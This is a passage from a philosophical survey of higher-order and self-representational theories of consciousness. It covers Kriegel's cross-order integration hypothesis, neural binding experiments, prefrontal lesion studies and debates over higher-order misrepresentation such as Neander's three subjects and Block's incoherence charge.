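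Some critics concluded that awareness of one's own experience isn't a kind of representation. Janzen (2012), in a review of the book, agrees with Kriegel that a conscious experience involves awareness of itself. But he finds the notion of self-representation opaque, and says it makes more sense to describe people as acquainted with their experiences. Acquaintance, in this sense, is a direct relation to something that must exist, so I can't be acquainted with a pink rat that isn't there, even though I can represent one.

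Kenneth Williford, who had earlier defended self-representation, moved to a similar view in *From self-representation to self-acquaintance*. He considers a theory on which colours as we experience them are represented but never real. If we knew of our own consciousness only by representing it, he argues, our evidence that it exists would be no better than our evidence for such colours. We might then be persuaded that there is no consciousness, which he regards as absurd. A causal theorist could answer that representing something is often good evidence for it, as when we see a tomato. But Williford wants more than good evidence, because he thinks it can't merely appear to us that things appear to us.

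According to Janzen, Kriegel prefers representation because acquaintance would be unlike any other mental relation. Like acquaintance, knowing requires its object to be real, since nobody can know something false. But knowing depends on believing, which doesn't require a real object, whereas acquaintance wouldn't depend on any relation of that kind. Janzen replies that consciousness is unfamiliar, so we should expect to need an unfamiliar relation to describe it. This reply is too easy, because it could be used to defend almost any mysterious theory of consciousness.

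Giustina makes a better argument in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*. She considers self-representationalism the most promising of the representational theories, but argues that the special kind of representation it needs is no more familiar than acquaintance. Kriegel's use of indirect representation supports her argument. He introduced it with examples of cabinets and apples so that he could explain self-representation in ordinary terms. If those examples don't carry over to W, self-representationalism largely loses the advantage of familiarity.

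Philosophers who appeal to acquaintance avoid the problem of the remainder only by assuming what Kriegel tried to explain. Williford holds that consciousness is acquainted with itself, and he leaves it to future empirical research to discover what acquaintance is. A philosopher who is satisfied with that answer does not need to divide the conscious state into parts.

### Giving up self-representation

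A part-whole theorist can also keep representation and drop the claim that W represents itself. This leaves version 10, in which H represents F and a real process joins them. The four difficulties Kriegel raised don't apply to this version, and neither do the examples of the fuel gauge and the photograph of the room. Integration still distinguishes it from Rosenthal's theory.

But giving up the claim conflicts with the principle that this whole family of theories began from, that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of it. In version 10 the conscious state is W, but H represents only F. The person is therefore aware of F and not of W, so by the original principle W isn't conscious. Lycan's argument has the same result, since the person has no representation of W.

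One way to avoid the problem is to agree with the extrinsic theorist who accepts integration that F, rather than W, is the conscious state. This respects the principle, but awareness would then be outside the conscious state, and W was introduced to put it inside.

The alternative is to weaken the principle, so that a state is conscious if the person is aware of some suitable part of it. Similarly, someone who is aware of the violins is aware of something in the orchestra's performance, even if she has never noticed the violas. A theorist can then keep W as the conscious state and accept that H remains in the background, as Gennaro does, but she has to explain why awareness of F should make the whole of W conscious, and not just F. The only answer in version 10 is that F and H are integrated.

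## 2005 to 2026: Neural binding as what joins the parts

Kriegel's account now depends on a process that integrates F with H, and he looked for one in the brain. He developed his cross-order integration model in several papers from 2002 on, including one in 2005 on the subjective character of experience. In a 2007 paper in *Consciousness and Cognition*, he turned the model into a hypothesis about the brain, which he kept in his 2009 book. On this hypothesis, F is activity in a sensory area, H is activity elsewhere, probably in the prefrontal cortex, and the person has a conscious experience only while some process binds the two.

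### Deriving a correlate from a theory

Neuroscientists usually search for the neural correlate of consciousness by comparing brain activity when people do and don't have a particular experience. Kriegel thinks this leaves what he calls "the why question" unanswered. In 1990, for example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that visual awareness goes with neurons firing in rhythm about 40 times a second. Even if experiments had confirmed this, we could still ask why that rhythm goes with experience.

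According to Closer To Truth's *Kriegel’s Cross-Order Self-Representation*, Kriegel works in the other direction, starting with a theory of what consciousness is and working out what its correlate must look like. F determines what an experience is of but doesn't ensure that there is an experience, so he takes the correlate of consciousness as such to be H plus its integration with F. This is slightly misleading, because every conscious state needs some F for H to integrate with, whether that is a perception of red or a pain.

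Kriegel uses brain data only when he asks where H might be. He favours the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. Higher-order theorists who favour this region often cite a 2006 experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham, in which people were equally good at telling a square from a diamond in two conditions but reported seeing the shape more often in one of them. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active in that condition. If H turned out to be elsewhere, Kriegel could keep the rest of the hypothesis.

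### A yellow ball in motion

The idea of binding comes from research on perception. When someone watches a yellow ball roll across a table, some cells in the visual cortex respond mainly to its colour and others, in a different area, mainly to its motion. Damage to the colour area can leave a person seeing only shades of grey, and damage to the motion area can make moving things seem to jump from place to place.

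The brain can hardly mismatch colour and motion when it sees only one moving ball. But if a yellow ball rolls left while a red one rolls right, some cells signal yellow and red, others signal left and right, and the brain has to keep track of which colour goes with which direction. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

In 1981 the theoretical neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain uses timing to join the features of an object, with cells that respond to the same object firing within a few milliseconds of each other. If a yellow object is on the left and a red one is on the right, the "yellow" cells would fire in step with the "left" cells, and the "red" cells would fire in step with the "right" cells at a slightly different time from the first pair.

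Wolf Singer's laboratory in Frankfurt reported evidence for neural binding in 1989, using recordings from the visual cortex of cats. The recorded cells responded to different places in the visual field. They fired in synchrony when one long bar swept across both places, but not when two short bars crossed the same places in opposite directions.

Later results were less favourable. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) showed monkeys two overlapping striped patterns that can look like either one moving surface or two transparent surfaces sliding over each other. On von der Malsburg's proposal, motion-sensitive cells should synchronise more when the stripes look like one surface, but Thiele and Stoner found that the cells synchronised less.

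Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon had objected more generally in 1999 that even if synchrony accompanies binding, it may only label the result. The brain first has to work out that the yellow and the leftward motion belong to one ball, and synchronised firing doesn't explain how it does that.

### From features to orders

Binding can also join information from different senses. In Kriegel's example, the brain combines a car's colour and sound into one representation by linking signals from the visual and auditory cortex. He proposes that the same general type of process unites F and H.

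It is unclear how closely the process that joins F to H is supposed to resemble feature binding. Closer To Truth attributes to Kriegel the view that the same relation binds features into an object and F to H. But in a note to his other 2007 paper, Kriegel writes that the process is probably different from feature binding, and that the brain may well have other ways of integrating information. If the process is different, evidence about colours and moving bars gives little support to the hypothesis.

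If the process is the same, another difficulty arises. Yellow and leftward motion belong together because one ball has both, just as one car has both a colour and a sound. But F is about the ball, while H is about the seeing of the ball, and nothing is both yellow and a perception. If the brain bound "seen" to "yellow" in the way it binds "moving" to "yellow", the result would still represent a ball, with being seen as one more of its features.

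Synchrony might instead determine which perception H is about. The visual system contains many first-order states at any moment, and H could be directed at one of them, F, by firing in step with it. This would help explain how H represents F, but Rosenthal needs to explain that too, and he could accept the mechanism and still count H and F as two states. Kriegel's version 10 requires H to be integrated with F as well as represent it, so Kriegel would still need a further process to integrate them.

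### What the hypothesis predicts

Kriegel and Rosenthal would disagree about a person who has a perception of a red tomato in the visual cortex and a suitable representation of that perception in the prefrontal cortex, with nothing binding the two. Only Rosenthal would say that the person consciously sees red.

Evidence that conscious seeing involves both regions can't settle this disagreement. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues) compares five leading theories as their supporters presented them. Some higher-order theorists now hold that sensory and higher-order areas jointly determine what an experience is like. Like Kriegel, they expect activity in both areas, but they don't require the two to form one state. Global workspace theorists also expect long-distance signals between these regions.

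Some of the best evidence that long-distance synchrony matters comes from a 2007 experiment by Lucia Melloni and colleagues. They briefly showed people words, only some of which were visible, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Both kinds of word increased fast rhythms locally, but only visible words produced a short burst of synchrony between widely separated regions.

Kriegel would expect this if the local activity belonged to F and the burst bound F to H. However, the experimenters had no separate measure of H, so they couldn't tell whether an invisible word produced an unbound H or no H at all. If there was no H, Rosenthal's theory would also predict that the word was unconscious.

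### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

If the prefrontal cortex produces H, damage there should disturb conscious experience. Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, examines the studies that higher-order theorists cite as evidence that such damage does.

In one study, Antoine Del Cul and colleagues showed people a target character, followed by a mask of four characters arranged in a cross. Patients with prefrontal damage needed a gap about 20 milliseconds longer between target and mask before they reported seeing the target. In another study, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of healthy people, who then rated a masked square and triangle as less clear.

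Kozuch argues that these effects are far too small. A person may experience colour, shape, distance and motion at every point in the visual field, and on a higher-order theory each of these needs its own H, or its own part of a very complex one. Someone who lost even a tenth of her higher-order states would therefore lose many conscious contents, leaving gaps in her experience like patches of blindness or patches without colour. The gaps would probably shift from moment to moment, because prefrontal neurons take part in many representations and aren't arranged like a map of the visual field.

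Nothing like this happened in the experiments. Del Cul's patients apparently still saw the mask and the background normally, so they lost at most the target's shape and its identity as a particular character. In Rounis's experiment, two stars masked the square and triangle in the same places, so people experienced a different shape there rather than no shape. Across all the studies he reviews, Kozuch finds evidence that people lost between zero and two conscious contents.

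One reply is that the rest of the prefrontal cortex takes over the work of the damaged part, as Kriegel himself and Lau and Rosenthal have suggested. Kozuch answers that adults rarely recover fully from brain damage, and that patients in these studies had lasting problems. In an experiment by Stephen Fleming and colleagues, patients with prefrontal damage chose which of two circles contained more dots. They were worse than other people at judging how confident they should be in their answers.

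Fleming's result poses a difficulty for Kriegel's account. The patients were worse at monitoring their own perception but showed no sign of seeing less. However, a confidence judgement may not require the kind of H Kriegel has in mind, since a person can be unsure what she saw without doubting that she saw something.

Another possible reply is that damage makes each higher-order state slower or weaker, whereas Kozuch assumes that it reduces how many a person can form. People would then have no trouble with ordinary scenes and would miss only faint or very brief stimuli, which is roughly what Del Cul found. This weakens the claim that prefrontal damage must leave large gaps, though it doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex produces H.

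In *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, Kozuch (2013) argued that lesion evidence counts against these theories. In the later paper, he aims to show only that the studies fail to support them. He acknowledges that the damage may have missed some regions that could produce H, and that H might be outside the prefrontal cortex.

Lesion studies are also limited as evidence in the dispute between Kriegel and Rosenthal. On both theories, a patient who loses H should lose conscious experience, so these studies bear on where H is and not on whether F and H must be bound. Damage to the fibres connecting the regions would be more relevant, because it could leave both representations in place.

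In one reported case, doctors stimulated the outer prefrontal cortex through electrodes inside the skull, and the patient became unresponsive, with a "dazed, fixed look". Kozuch points out that an unresponsive patient may still have experiences, and that the current may also have disturbed connected areas. Disrupted connections would fit Kriegel's hypothesis, but the case doesn't show that they caused the patient's unresponsiveness.

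### The Cogitate experiments

The largest relevant study, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), tested the two theories in its title but not Kriegel's. Supporters of both agreed in advance on the experiments and on which results would count against their theories.

The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants watched for a few target pictures, and the main analyses used pictures irrelevant to that task.

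Workspace theorists predicted that visual areas responding to faces or objects would synchronise with the prefrontal cortex between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared. Kriegel's hypothesis suggests a similar prediction. If seeing a face involves binding F to a prefrontal H, face areas should be more closely connected with the prefrontal cortex when people see faces than when they see objects.

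The measure agreed on in advance tested whether the rhythms at two sites kept a steady timing relative to each other. The electrodes detected no such synchrony between these visual areas and the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period. This is only modest evidence against synchrony, since the data were between 2.6 and 5.3 times as likely without it as with it. Poor coverage is unlikely to explain the result, because the prefrontal cortex had 472 electrodes.

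The magnetic recordings did show synchrony between face areas and the prefrontal cortex, but it came early and in slower rhythms. It arose mostly because both areas responded to the appearance of the same picture, just as two people who jump at a loud bang move together without coordinating.

The researchers then tried a measure they had not planned as the main test. They removed the standard response to the picture and checked whether signals in two areas rose and fell together. This time the electrodes showed a connection between the prefrontal cortex and both face and object areas, in fast rhythms and in the predicted period. The face result came from 81 electrodes in 19 patients and the object result from 57 electrodes in 14. Functional MRI showed a similar connection between a face area and the lower part of the frontal cortex, but none between object areas and the prefrontal cortex.

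The two measures can give different results because two brain areas can become more active together without their neurons firing in time with each other. Von der Malsburg's proposal is about timing, so the unplanned result is evidence that frontal and visual areas interact, but not that they bind anything by firing within milliseconds of each other. The planned result counts against prefrontal binding by synchrony, though not decisively, because it is hard to measure precise timing from the combined activity of many neurons. Kriegel could also say that some other kind of interaction integrates F and H, but he would then have to explain how.

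### What the frontal signals contained

The consortium also tested what a computer could decode about a picture from activity in each region. It could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70 percent accuracy using the prefrontal ones. It could also decode which way a face was turned with about 95 percent accuracy from the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal electrodes.

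People presumably saw which way the faces were turned. If H is in the prefrontal cortex and describes F in full, H should include that information. The Cogitate Consortium and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience. Theories in which the prefrontal cortex only makes content elsewhere conscious are not affected in the same way, and Kozuch places Kriegel's theory in this group. Mudrik and colleagues describe recent theories in which H is "lean" and indicates only how precise or reliable F is, so H would not need to repeat the direction of the face.

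The short duration of the signals may be a bigger problem for Kriegel. In the electrode recordings, the prefrontal information about whether a picture showed a face or an object lasted only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, even when the picture stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists could already explain such a gap, because they hold that the workspace updates when an experience begins and ends, and that the brain stores the content in between without ongoing activity.

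Kriegel can't easily borrow this explanation. Because his W is a complex, F and H must stay bound for as long as someone consciously sees the face. The brain might store H silently, but synchrony is a pattern of activity, so it couldn't bind a silent H to F. He could reply that a lean H produces a signal too weak to detect, or that H is somewhere else.

Everyone in the study saw the pictures consciously, so the study is a good test of whether a proposed mechanism is always present in conscious seeing. But it can't show that people would stop seeing if the mechanism failed.

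### Does synchrony unite anything?

Even if researchers found precise synchrony between F and H, it might show only that the brain treats the two as related. Two suitcases with matching tags will probably travel together, but they are still two suitcases. This is Shadlen and Movshon's objection about labels again, and it matters more for Kriegel than for von der Malsburg. The brain can solve the two-ball problem just by tracking what goes with what, but Kriegel also needs F and H to become parts of one state.

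He could appeal to what synchrony lets the parts do. According to Closer To Truth, integration in his sense produces a representation whose functional role exceeds the combined roles of its parts. A neuron that receives signals from both regions might fire only when the signals arrive together. F and H would then together have an effect that neither has alone, and the effect would stop if they were no longer synchronized.

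This gives a clear meaning to the new causal powers that Kriegel expects of W. But the neurons that respond to the joint signal might form their own representation of both the ball and the seeing of it. That representation would be a third state, caused by F and H, and it would be more natural to call it the conscious state than to call F and H the conscious state's two parts. Kriegel would have to say that the joint effect makes F and H one state even before anything responds to it. Binding also wouldn't guarantee that H describes F correctly, as Picciuto points out.

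Some neuroscientists distinguish unity from communication. *Hierarchical consciousness* (Riddle and Schooler, 2024) describes the brain as a hierarchy of "observer windows", each of which integrates information within its own limits. Strong synchrony with no delay holds a window together, but when two windows at the same level exchange information, their rhythms align with a delay.

By this standard, if the visual and prefrontal cortex shared a rhythm with a delay, they would count as two communicating systems, which is closer to Rosenthal's picture than to Kriegel's. Such a delay wouldn't be surprising, because signals take time to travel from the back of the brain to the front. But this classification comes from one model, and Kriegel needn't accept it.

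Riddle and Schooler also distinguish binding from abstraction. Binding produces a more detailed representation that keeps all the features, while abstraction produces a different kind of representation, as when the brain represents a path from a series of places. They expect abstraction to appear as slow rhythms controlling the strength of fast ones. They use "higher-order" to mean more abstract, not about a mental state, so their model isn't a version of Kriegel's. But the step from seeing a ball to being aware of seeing it seems at least as much like abstraction as like adding a colour to a shape. If so, researchers who look only for synchrony may be looking for the wrong signal.

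### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

As with Gennaro's feedback loops, a test would have to disturb the connection between F and H while leaving both in place. Experimenters could show people barely visible faces and houses, and use activity in the visual cortex to tell which picture F represents. They would also need a prefrontal signal for H, and could look in earlier trials for one that distinguishes seeing a face from imagining it.

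They could then apply weak rhythmic currents to both regions, in step on some trials and out of step on others, while keeping the strength constant. Riddle and Schooler cite an experiment in which stimulating the prefrontal cortex with a combination of slow and fast rhythms improved working memory more than either rhythm did alone. So the pattern of stimulation can matter as well as the amount.

If people stopped seeing the pictures when the currents were out of step, while both signals remained, the result would favour Kriegel. If they still saw the pictures after the currents had ended the synchrony, it would favour Rosenthal, or at least count against synchrony as the process that binds F and H. The experimenters would have to check that the currents hadn't weakened H, since regions may communicate less well when their rhythms are out of step.

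Finding out what people consciously see is a harder problem. On Rosenthal's theory, someone who says "I see a face" is expressing H. If H survives without binding, she may keep saying this even if Kriegel is right that she no longer consciously sees the face. Kriegel would then have to say either that she is sincerely mistaken or that H can guide reports only when it is bound to F.

If she says instead that she sees nothing, Rosenthal can reply that the prefrontal signal wasn't H, because someone who thinks she is seeing a face would not sincerely deny seeing one. That reply would be less convincing if the same signal had reliably accompanied reports of seeing in every other condition. Rosenthal would then have to identify something else that the out-of-step currents had changed.

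## 2008 to 2022: What happens when the parts do not match

Suppose that some process does bind F and H, but H describes F wrongly. For example, I am looking at a red tomato and F represents it as red, but H has the content "I am seeing green". Weisberg (2010), in *Misrepresenting consciousness*, traces the worry that this could happen to David Armstrong, who noted that one element in a causal process can always occur without the other. If representation is a natural process, whatever normally makes H fit F can sometimes fail.

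Critics had pressed this point against Rosenthal since the late 1990s. Part-whole theorists offered their view partly as a way to avoid it.

### Neander's three subjects

In 1998 the philosopher Karen Neander compared three people, here called Grace, Ruth and Nora. Grace has a visual perception of green, Ruth has one of red, and Nora has no visual perception at all. All three have the same higher-order representation of themselves as seeing green. Ruth's case is a mismatch, because her higher-order representation represents her perception as having a content it lacks. Nora's is a targetless representation, because she has no visual perception for it to be about.

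Grace presumably experiences green. It is harder to say what Ruth and Nora experience, because in higher-order theories F determines what an experience is like and H makes it conscious, a split that Neander called the division of phenomenal labour. If Ruth experiences red, she is in no way aware of her experience as one of red, and the fact that her H is about green has no effect on what she experiences. If she experiences green, her perception of red has no effect.

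Rosenthal answers that all three experience green. They have access to their own perceptions only through H, so their cases are "subjectively indistinguishable". Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, adds that F still has other effects. An unconscious perception of red can prime later judgements and change how fast people react to the next thing they see, but it affects what the experience is like only by causing a suitable H.

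Alex Byrne had already objected in 1997 that this undermines the theory's explanation of consciousness. The theory was meant to explain how two unconscious states combine to make a conscious one. If Nora has a full experience of green, one unconscious thought is enough, and we need to know why that thought produces an experience when most thoughts don't. Neander's own objection was that the felt qualities of experience are supposed to belong to F, so if an experience can occur without F, the theory is no longer explaining those qualities.

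Weisberg replies that both objections assume that consciousness is an intrinsic quality of a state. Higher-order theorists begin with the transitivity principle, so they only have to explain how things seem to Nora, and a thought about herself can explain that. So Nora's case doesn't refute the theory if the transitivity principle is granted. But Byrne could grant it and still ask why having such a thought should be like anything for her.

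### Do such errors occur?

Rosenthal thinks real people are sometimes in Ruth's position. Some dental patients seem to feel pain when the dentist drills, although an anaesthetic or a missing nerve makes pain impossible. Once they learn that they are probably feeling vibration and fear, the drilling no longer seems painful, but they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. Rosenthal concludes that their awareness misrepresented the sensation.

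Picciuto discusses a similar mistake, in which someone waiting for the drill takes a tickle for a pain. On his account, the brain misclassifies the sensation before it becomes conscious, so F already represents a pain and H describes F correctly. This would also explain the dental patients, because what they learn from the dentist would change F, and H would change with it.

Rosenthal's everyday examples are also open to other readings. At a glance, the shirts in a crowd may look simply red or blue, although the visual states presumably represent particular shades. But leaving out the shade isn't a mistake, just as a witness who calls a crimson car red hasn't misdescribed it. Rosenthal also cites a 2008 study by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which people felt more pain when they thought that someone was hurting them on purpose. He assumes that the same stimulus caused the same pain, so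 awareness must have misrepresented the pain's intensity in one of the two conditions. But believing that the harm was intentional could have made the pain itself worse.

Lycan accepts that H can be wrong or lack a target, but says such cases may be quite rare. This doesn't answer Byrne or Neander, whose arguments require only that such cases be possible.

### Block's charge of incoherence

In 2011 Ned Block used cases like Nora's to argue that the higher-order approach is "defunct". His target was what he calls the ambitious version. As *Phenomenally HOT* explains, a modest theory tries to say only what it is for a state to be conscious in the sense that its subject is aware of it. An ambitious theory also tries to explain what experience is like. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, set out Block's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

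1. Nora has an experience of green, so she is in a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious only if its subject is aware of being in it.
3. Nora has no perception of green to be aware of, and she isn't aware of H.

The second and third claims imply that she is in no conscious state, which contradicts the first. Farrell also argues, in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, that targetless representation leads ambitious theories into a contradiction, and concludes that these theories fail.

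Rosenthal replies that Nora's perception of green is conscious even though it doesn't exist. Lau and Brown suggest that this sounds less strange if it means only that H describes such a perception. Similarly, if I believe that you wrote a letter of complaint, the letter I have in mind has a content even if you never wrote it. The comparison doesn't help much, because the letter doesn't exist, whereas Nora's experience is supposed to be happening now.

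Other defenders reject a different step. Jonah Wilberg argued in 2010 that higher-order theorists can easily handle such cases, because consciousness is a property of actual mental states and the relevant state is missing here. Berger, in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, denies Wilberg's premise. If consciousness belongs to the person, Nora can be conscious without being in a conscious state. Brown has proposed that there is something it is like to be in H, even in Grace's case, and never anything it is like to be in F. Weisberg (2011) readily accepts Block's charge that he abuses the notion of what experience is like, but says that the only incoherence comes from Block's own notion.

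Berger's and Brown's proposals both remove the contradiction by accepting that H can produce an experience on its own, which Byrne found hard to understand.

### How part-whole theories seemed to escape

On a part-whole theory, the conscious state is W, and W can't exist without F. Nora has only H, so she isn't in a conscious state and experiences nothing. This avoids Block's contradiction while still making consciousness depend on a relation between two things that are not conscious by themselves.

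A drawback of this answer is that Nora seems to herself to be seeing green, without any inference that she is aware of, and yet has no experience. Picciuto calls the answer ad hoc when an extrinsic theorist gives it, since on that theory a conscious state is just a state one is aware of in the right way. Kriegel has a better reason to give it, because he also requires F and integration.

But the requirement that F exist is easy to meet. Suppose Nora is listening to a flute, and her brain binds the thought that she is seeing green to her perception of the note. F and W now both exist, but she still has no perception of green. Rosenthal calls the difference between the two theories trivial because, even if H has to belong to the state it is about, it could represent that state as having mental properties that the state lacks. Kriegel could insist that H be bound to a perception of the right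 kind, but then he would be requiring some accuracy as well as integration.

### Weisberg's argument

Kriegel and others had claimed that Rosenthal's theory fails to capture how intimately people are related to their own experiences, and that mismatches show this. In *Same old, same old*, Weisberg (2008) replied that part-whole theories don't avoid the objection, because a state with two representational parts divides the phenomenal labour just as two states do.

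The connection that makes W a complex can hold even when one part is wrong about the other. A photograph and the wrong caption can still be parts of the same newspaper page. Similarly, Ruth may have a perception of red and an H about green that some process has joined into one W. This raises the question Neander put to Rosenthal of whether she experiences red or green.

According to Kidd, Weisberg concludes that the part-whole theorist is in no better position to explain consciousness than the extrinsic theorist. Weisberg thinks Rosenthal can accept mismatches, so he doesn't offer them as a refutation of Kriegel. But a philosopher who gave up Rosenthal's theory because of Ruth has no reason to prefer a theory on which Ruth is still possible.

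### A circle, a square and four answers

In Picciuto's example, F represents a circle, H represents F as a perception of a square, and both belong to one W.

If F determines what the experience is like, the person sees a circle. This keeps the natural idea that things look as they do because of how we perceive them. But she is aware of her experience only as an experience of a square. If she describes that awareness, she will say that she sees a square, and she will be wrong about her current experience. The shape specified in H also makes no difference, since any H would have produced the same experience. A theorist who accepts this might as well remove the shape from H, so that nothing in H can conflict with F. Quotational theories do roughly this.

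If H determines what she experiences, she sees a square, as Rosenthal would say. It is then hard to explain why W needs F. Without the perception of the circle she would experience nothing, but with it she would experience a square. It would be very odd if seeing a square required a perception of a circle that contributed nothing to how the square looked. Rosenthal avoids this problem because he says that H would produce the same experience without F. Picciuto adds that if H determines the experience, W contains a perception of which she is completely unaware, even though H is supposed to make her aware of it.

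If F and H jointly determine the experience, one can be vaguer than the other without difficulty. H might represent the person as seeing some shape, and F could specify a circle. When F and H conflict, it's unclear what experience they would produce. She might see a square with rounded corners, but neither F nor H represents one, so the brain would need a third representation to combine them, and that could be wrong too. She might instead see a circle and a square overlapping. Then she would have an experience of a circle without being aware of it as one, which is the difficulty that arose when F alone determined the experience. A blend is even harder to imagine for Ruth, since people don't ordinarily see anything as reddish green.

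Finally, the theorist can say that no conscious state arises, which avoids choosing between the circle and the square. But the person's visual system is working, and she believes, in what seems to her a direct way, that she is seeing something. She may point to the shape and talk about it while experiencing nothing. The theorist must also say how much error prevents a conscious state from arising. If any error does, a person whose H gets a shade of blue slightly wrong would have a hole in her view of the sky. If small errors do not, F and H will differ slightly in some experiences, and the theorist must still say which one determines what she experiences.

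### Gennaro's requirement of a match

Gennaro accepts this last answer. In a 2022 paper, he writes that the complex conscious state doesn't exist if H misrepresents F or if there is no F. Whenever the state does exist, H represents F correctly. He is willing to call this a kind of infallibility, but he thinks it is harmless. When I consciously see a green car, I am certain that I am having that perception, but I could still be hallucinating the car.

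He also separates this from introspection, where people do make mistakes. Someone may think they are angry when they are really jealous. That thought is conscious and distinct from the state it is about, so it can be wrong without preventing that state from being conscious.

David Pereplyotchik, who prefers Rosenthal's theory, objects that Gennaro has no argument for assuming that H is accurate in every such state. He sees room for error as a strength of Rosenthal's theory, because it helps explain phenomena such as dental fear and the hallucinations of some people with brain damage. Gennaro could reply that dental fear involves introspection, since the patient is anxiously attending to a sensation, and that his own theory has always allowed introspective mistakes.

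Gennaro claims that a mistaken H never results in a conscious state, not that the brain never produces one. Similarly, people can have false beliefs, but they can't know something false. However, truth is part of what we mean by "knowledge", while what we ordinarily mean by "conscious" doesn't require H to describe F correctly. To answer the objection about accuracy, Gennaro still needs to explain why an error should prevent an experience.

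He points to the neural feedback between F and H. This might well reduce errors, since each part can adjust to the other, but it can still leave them mismatched. Picciuto similarly objects that Gennaro never explains why the circle and the square couldn't be related closely enough to form one state.

Gennaro has elsewhere required only a partial match of concepts, so his account also faces the problem of partial errors. Suppose F represents a red circle and H represents F as a perception of a red square. If the shared concept of red is enough for an experience, he must say which shape the person sees. If it isn't enough, he needs to say how exact the match has to be.

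### Kidd's reply

Kidd thinks Gennaro was right to make H infallible but wrong merely to stipulate it. He tries to explain why H can't misrepresent F when both belong to a conscious state. He claims that such an error is contingently impossible, meaning that it could happen in some possible world but not in ours. Similarly, nothing in our world can travel faster than light, although a world with different laws is conceivable.

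He wants the error to be possible in some possible world because he wants a naturalistic theory, and the natural relations that make a representation accurate could have been different. An H that was accurate in every world would not be that kind of representation. But if H could be wrong in our world, Weisberg's problem would return.

So Kidd looks for a kind of content that would be reliable in this way. He rejects descriptions, even ones that fit only a single perception, because that perception might be one I had yesterday and not the one now joined to H. He also considers a view he associates with Bertrand Russell, on which the content of H is the very state that H refers to, so H couldn't differ from F in any possible world. Kidd thinks this is too strong, unless we also accept the controversial idea that the natural relations behind representation hold necessarily.

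He settles on indexical content. The word "here" has a meaning distinct from any particular place, but when I use it, it picks out the place where I am. H could pick out F in a similar way, as the perception that accompanies it in W. Since W can't exist without such a perception, H is sure to have a target.

This explains how H could be sure to pick out the right state, but it is less clear that H must also describe that state correctly. A label that reads "this jar contains raspberry jam" can't refer to the wrong jar, but it can be false. In the same way, an H with the content "this is a perception of a square" could pick out a perception of a circle and misdescribe it. To rule this out, H would have to refer to F's qualities in the same indexical way, with a content like "I am seeing *this*". F would then determine what the experience is like. But Ruth's H classifies her perception as one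 of green. Kidd would have replaced that H with one that doesn't classify anything, without showing that an H like Ruth's can't be wrong.

*Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, a blog post about Kidd's paper, objects that an extrinsic theorist could give the same indexical content to a separate thought, so indexicals don't favour either theory. I think this is only half right, because a separate thought with the content "I am seeing *this*" could occur when there is no perception for "this" to refer to, whereas a thought inside W always has one. The post's better point is that Kidd allows H to lack a target or be wrong in some possible worlds, and we can still ask what the person there would experience.

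### Van Gulick, Carruthers and Kriegel

Van Gulick's theory has no separate H, which seems to leave nothing that could misdescribe F. Picciuto agrees that it rules out such errors, but objects to it on other grounds. Kidd is more doubtful. Van Gulick says the structure of the global state excludes any "problematic mismatch", but he doesn't explain which mismatches would be problematic. Kidd's doubt seems justified. If the global state grasps F's content because many systems have adapted to it, some of them may respond to a perception of a circle as they normally respond to perceptions of squares. The theory doesn't specify what the person would then experience.

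On Carruthers's dual-content theory, a perception must carry the second content, "seems red", so targetless representation is impossible. But Picciuto points out that the mind-reading system might "misconsume" the perception. If the system were disposed to treat a perception of red as one of green, the second content would apparently be "seems green". The same state would then represent red and represent itself as seeming green, which would be Ruth's case without a separate H.

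Picciuto objects to Kriegel that binding can join F and H whether or not they agree. He considers the reply that binding is only one way the brain might integrate them. That is true, but nothing else in Kriegel's account requires F and H to agree. Kriegel could say that W is like whatever H represents it as being like. Picciuto then asks why Kriegel needs F's qualities to explain experience.

### Experience without a matching perception

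Lau and Brown argue that some real people may have experiences for which F is missing or too weak. If so, part-whole theorists can't dismiss Nora's case by saying she experiences nothing.

Lau and Brown's most dramatic example is Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with damaged vision hallucinate faces, objects and elaborate patterns. These people usually know they are hallucinating and can clearly describe what they see. In rare cases, the damage includes the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Lau and Brown suppose, as Block was inclined to, that first-order visual representations depend on activity there. If so, people with this damage have vivid experiences without the relevant F, and H is probably producing them.

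A part-whole theorist can reject the supposition. None of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and areas outside the primary visual cortex can represent the faces and shapes that the patients hallucinated. Lau and Brown themselves think these areas are the better place to look for first-order representations. So the patients may have had an F that misrepresented the world and an H that described F correctly. *Why the rare Charles Bonnet cases are not evidence of misrepresentation* likewise concludes that the argument relies on a hidden premise and can't support the kind of error higher-order theorists have in mind.

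The second example comes from experiments by Dobromir Rahnev, Brian Maniscalco and colleagues. They showed people striped patterns, some where the person was attending and some elsewhere. The unattended patterns had stronger contrast, so that people were equally good at detecting patterns in both places. Yet people more often said they saw a pattern in the unattended place, including when there was none. When asked which way the stripes tilted, they judged the unattended patterns no more accurately but rated them as more visible.

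In a follow-up with functional MRI, participants were more confident when activity in attention areas was low, but their early visual areas were no more active on average. Lau and Brown conclude that the perceptual signal was too weak to account for the experience, and that H accounted for the rest. They doubt that participants were answering carelessly, because the effect persisted when the experimenters told participants after each trial whether they had been right.

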